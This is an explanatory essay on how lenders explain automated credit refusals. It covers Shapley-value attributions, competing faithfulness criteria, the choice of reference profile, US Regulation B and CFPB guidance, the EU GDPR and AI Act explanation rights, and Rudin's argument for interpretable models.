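Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year and uses a student with a 1 per cent error rate to find the reasons. About 1,000 people a year would receive a wrong reason. Each person gets only one letter, so the errors don't average out for them, and they have no way to know that the reason is wrong. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 per cent would still leave about 100 people a year with a wrong reason. Calibrated bounds could help the lender send doubtful cases to the teacher, but those bounds also hold only for a share of applicants.

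The lender may not need a student. The model's 12 factors have 4,096 subsets, so the lender can compute exact Shapley values from 4,096 model outputs per applicant. US lenders generally have 30 days to send the notice, so saving a few seconds matters little. Exact computation removes the sampling error and the imitation error, but the lender still has to decide whether Shapley values identify the right reasons.

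### Three explanations and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues show that a user must choose a criterion before asking whether an explanation is faithful. In their example, a model has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions using three common criteria:

- *Infidelity* measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when one feature is removed. (Other versions of this criterion use other changes.)
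- *Sufficiency* keeps only the two highest-scored features and measures how much of the output remains.
- *Comprehensiveness* removes those two features and measures how far the output falls.

| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Output with only the top two (higher is better) | Output without the top two (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
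| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

Each attribution is better on one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of changing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. Every number is exact, so none of this comes from sampling or imitation.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in a common form and find that they differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices are open because a list of scores can be interpreted in different ways. It could be read as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes, or as a claim that a few features are enough. The right interpretation has to depend on the intended use.

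They test this idea on a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. The method groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

The reference profile can change the reasons. Suppose each percentage point of credit utilization (the share of available credit in use) adds 0.05 to an applicant's risk score, and each missing year of credit history adds 0.4. An applicant has 50 per cent utilization and four years of history. If the reference is someone who was barely approved, with 30 per cent utilization and five years of history, utilization contributes 1.0 and history 0.4. If the reference is an excellent customer, with 20 per cent and 12 years, utilization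 contributes 1.5 and history 3.2. Both calculations are correct, but the main reason changes from utilization to history.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile near the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the application failed and help the applicant qualify. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published example uses a much stronger profile.

Interactions between factors are harder to settle. In another example from the same paper, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give history and utilization 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting utilization alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilization figure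 was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If the penalty of 4 applies when either factor is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would get zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking a notice should use.

### What US law requires

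The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor in the United States that refuses an application to state the principal reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. The regulation's official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A creditor that uses a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But it can choose how to select the reasons and doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

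Small errors in attribution scores therefore don't matter unless they change which factors appear in the notice. But the duty applies to every notice, so a lender is still responsible for a wrong one even if its notices are accurate on average. Regulation B does excuse inadvertent errors, meaning clerical, mechanical or electronic ones that happen despite reasonable precautions. A lender might struggle to argue that errors were inadvertent if it chose the method knowing its error rate.

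In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that creditors must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB added that explanation methods applied after the decision approximate the model, and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

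The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In a notice covering many guidance documents, the CFPB (2025) explained that agencies should impose binding duties only through regulations and individual cases. The statute and the official interpretation remain in place. Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 rule removed the effects test, under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its effects, but kept the duty to give reasons.

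The footnote's advice still makes practical sense, because a lender that can't validate its explanations can't know whether its notices meet Regulation B's accuracy requirement.

### What EU law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR's right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The credit agency then gave her information suggesting her credit was very good. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

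The Court ruled that people subject to such automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and of any difference between the real assessment and the result the agency had communicated. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. Providing the model's code would therefore also fail the legal test, even though the code is perfectly faithful to the model.

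The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A learned explainer is well suited to generating such statements, because the lender can check them with the target model. If the explainer identifies utilization as decisive, the lender can lower it from 50 to 30 per cent and run the target model again. If the application then passes, the statement about that change is true, whatever the explainer's average error. If the explainer identifies the wrong factor, the lender has to do another run, but the applicant isn't misled.

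An Austrian court had also asked whether the customer must be able to verify the explanation herself. Its expert had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice didn't adopt that recommendation as a minimum. But a company that withholds information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An official with that access could test far more than the outside auditors whom Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied.

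*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds another right. When a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and has legal or similarly significant effects, the affected person can ask the organization using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR right in the Austrian case applies only to fully automated decisions. Credit scoring systems are covered, but software that reads scans generally is not, because it falls under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

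The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and makes no exception for Article 86, so the right appears to apply already. However, the rules that classify credit scoring and other stand-alone systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards as the reason for the later date. It is uncertain whether a system can count as high-risk under Article 86 before the classification rules apply.

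None of these laws requires a mathematical guarantee. Regulation B requires accurate and specific reasons, the GDPR requires an intelligible account of the procedure actually used, and Article 86 requires a clear and meaningful explanation. A verified explanation could help an organization show that its account is accurate, but it might be too long to be useful.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

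In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black-box models. She recommends models simple enough for people to follow directly, such as short lists of rules. She argues that an explanation that is wrong for a tenth of cases gives people no good reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

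Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. When the inputs are a few meaningful facts about a person, she sees little reason to accept a black box and then approximate it.

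She also claims more generally that an explanation completely faithful to a model would have to be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. This is true of a simple model meant to stand in for the original on every input, but not of narrower claims. A sufficient reason, for example, can be exactly right and much shorter than the model.

Interpretable models also leave some problems with loan notices unsolved. The risk score based on utilization and credit history is fully transparent, yet the main reason for its result still changed with the reference profile. A lender using an interpretable model does not need to approximate its behaviour, but still has to choose which true statements to tell the applicant.

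A common reply to Rudin is that an approximate explanation with a published error rate can be better than none. Suppose an applicant's credit file has ten entries and one of them, which is mistaken, caused the refusal. With no explanation, she might check one entry at random and have a 10 per cent chance of finding the mistake. An explainer that is right 90 per cent of the time raises that chance to 90 per cent. If a correct reason is worth $b$ to her and following a wrong one costs her $c$, the explanation helps on average when

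$$0.9\,b>0.1\,c,$$

or when a wrong reason costs less than nine times what a correct one is worth. Checking an entry takes perhaps an hour, so the explanation is worthwhile. Spending two years paying off the wrong debt could change the answer.

This reply holds only if the published rate applies to her, but the errors may be concentrated among people like her. It also covers only what the explanation does for the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Congress also wanted adverse-action notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to discriminate. An error rate of 10 per cent would make it easy for a dishonest lender to hide a forbidden reason. To discourage discrimination, a regulator needs a way to check individual notices against the model.

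Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for loans, where the inputs are few and meaningful and lenders have long used simple scorecards. It is weaker for scans. Prototype networks are among the interpretable models she recommends for images, but Soria and colleagues showed that these networks' short explanations are often insufficient. If a black-box model detects tumours more accurately than any interpretable one, more patients could die if a hospital rejects it. The hospital can use the model without asking clinicians to trust its explanations by testing its diagnoses against confirmed results and treating the highlighted regions only as suggestions about where to look.
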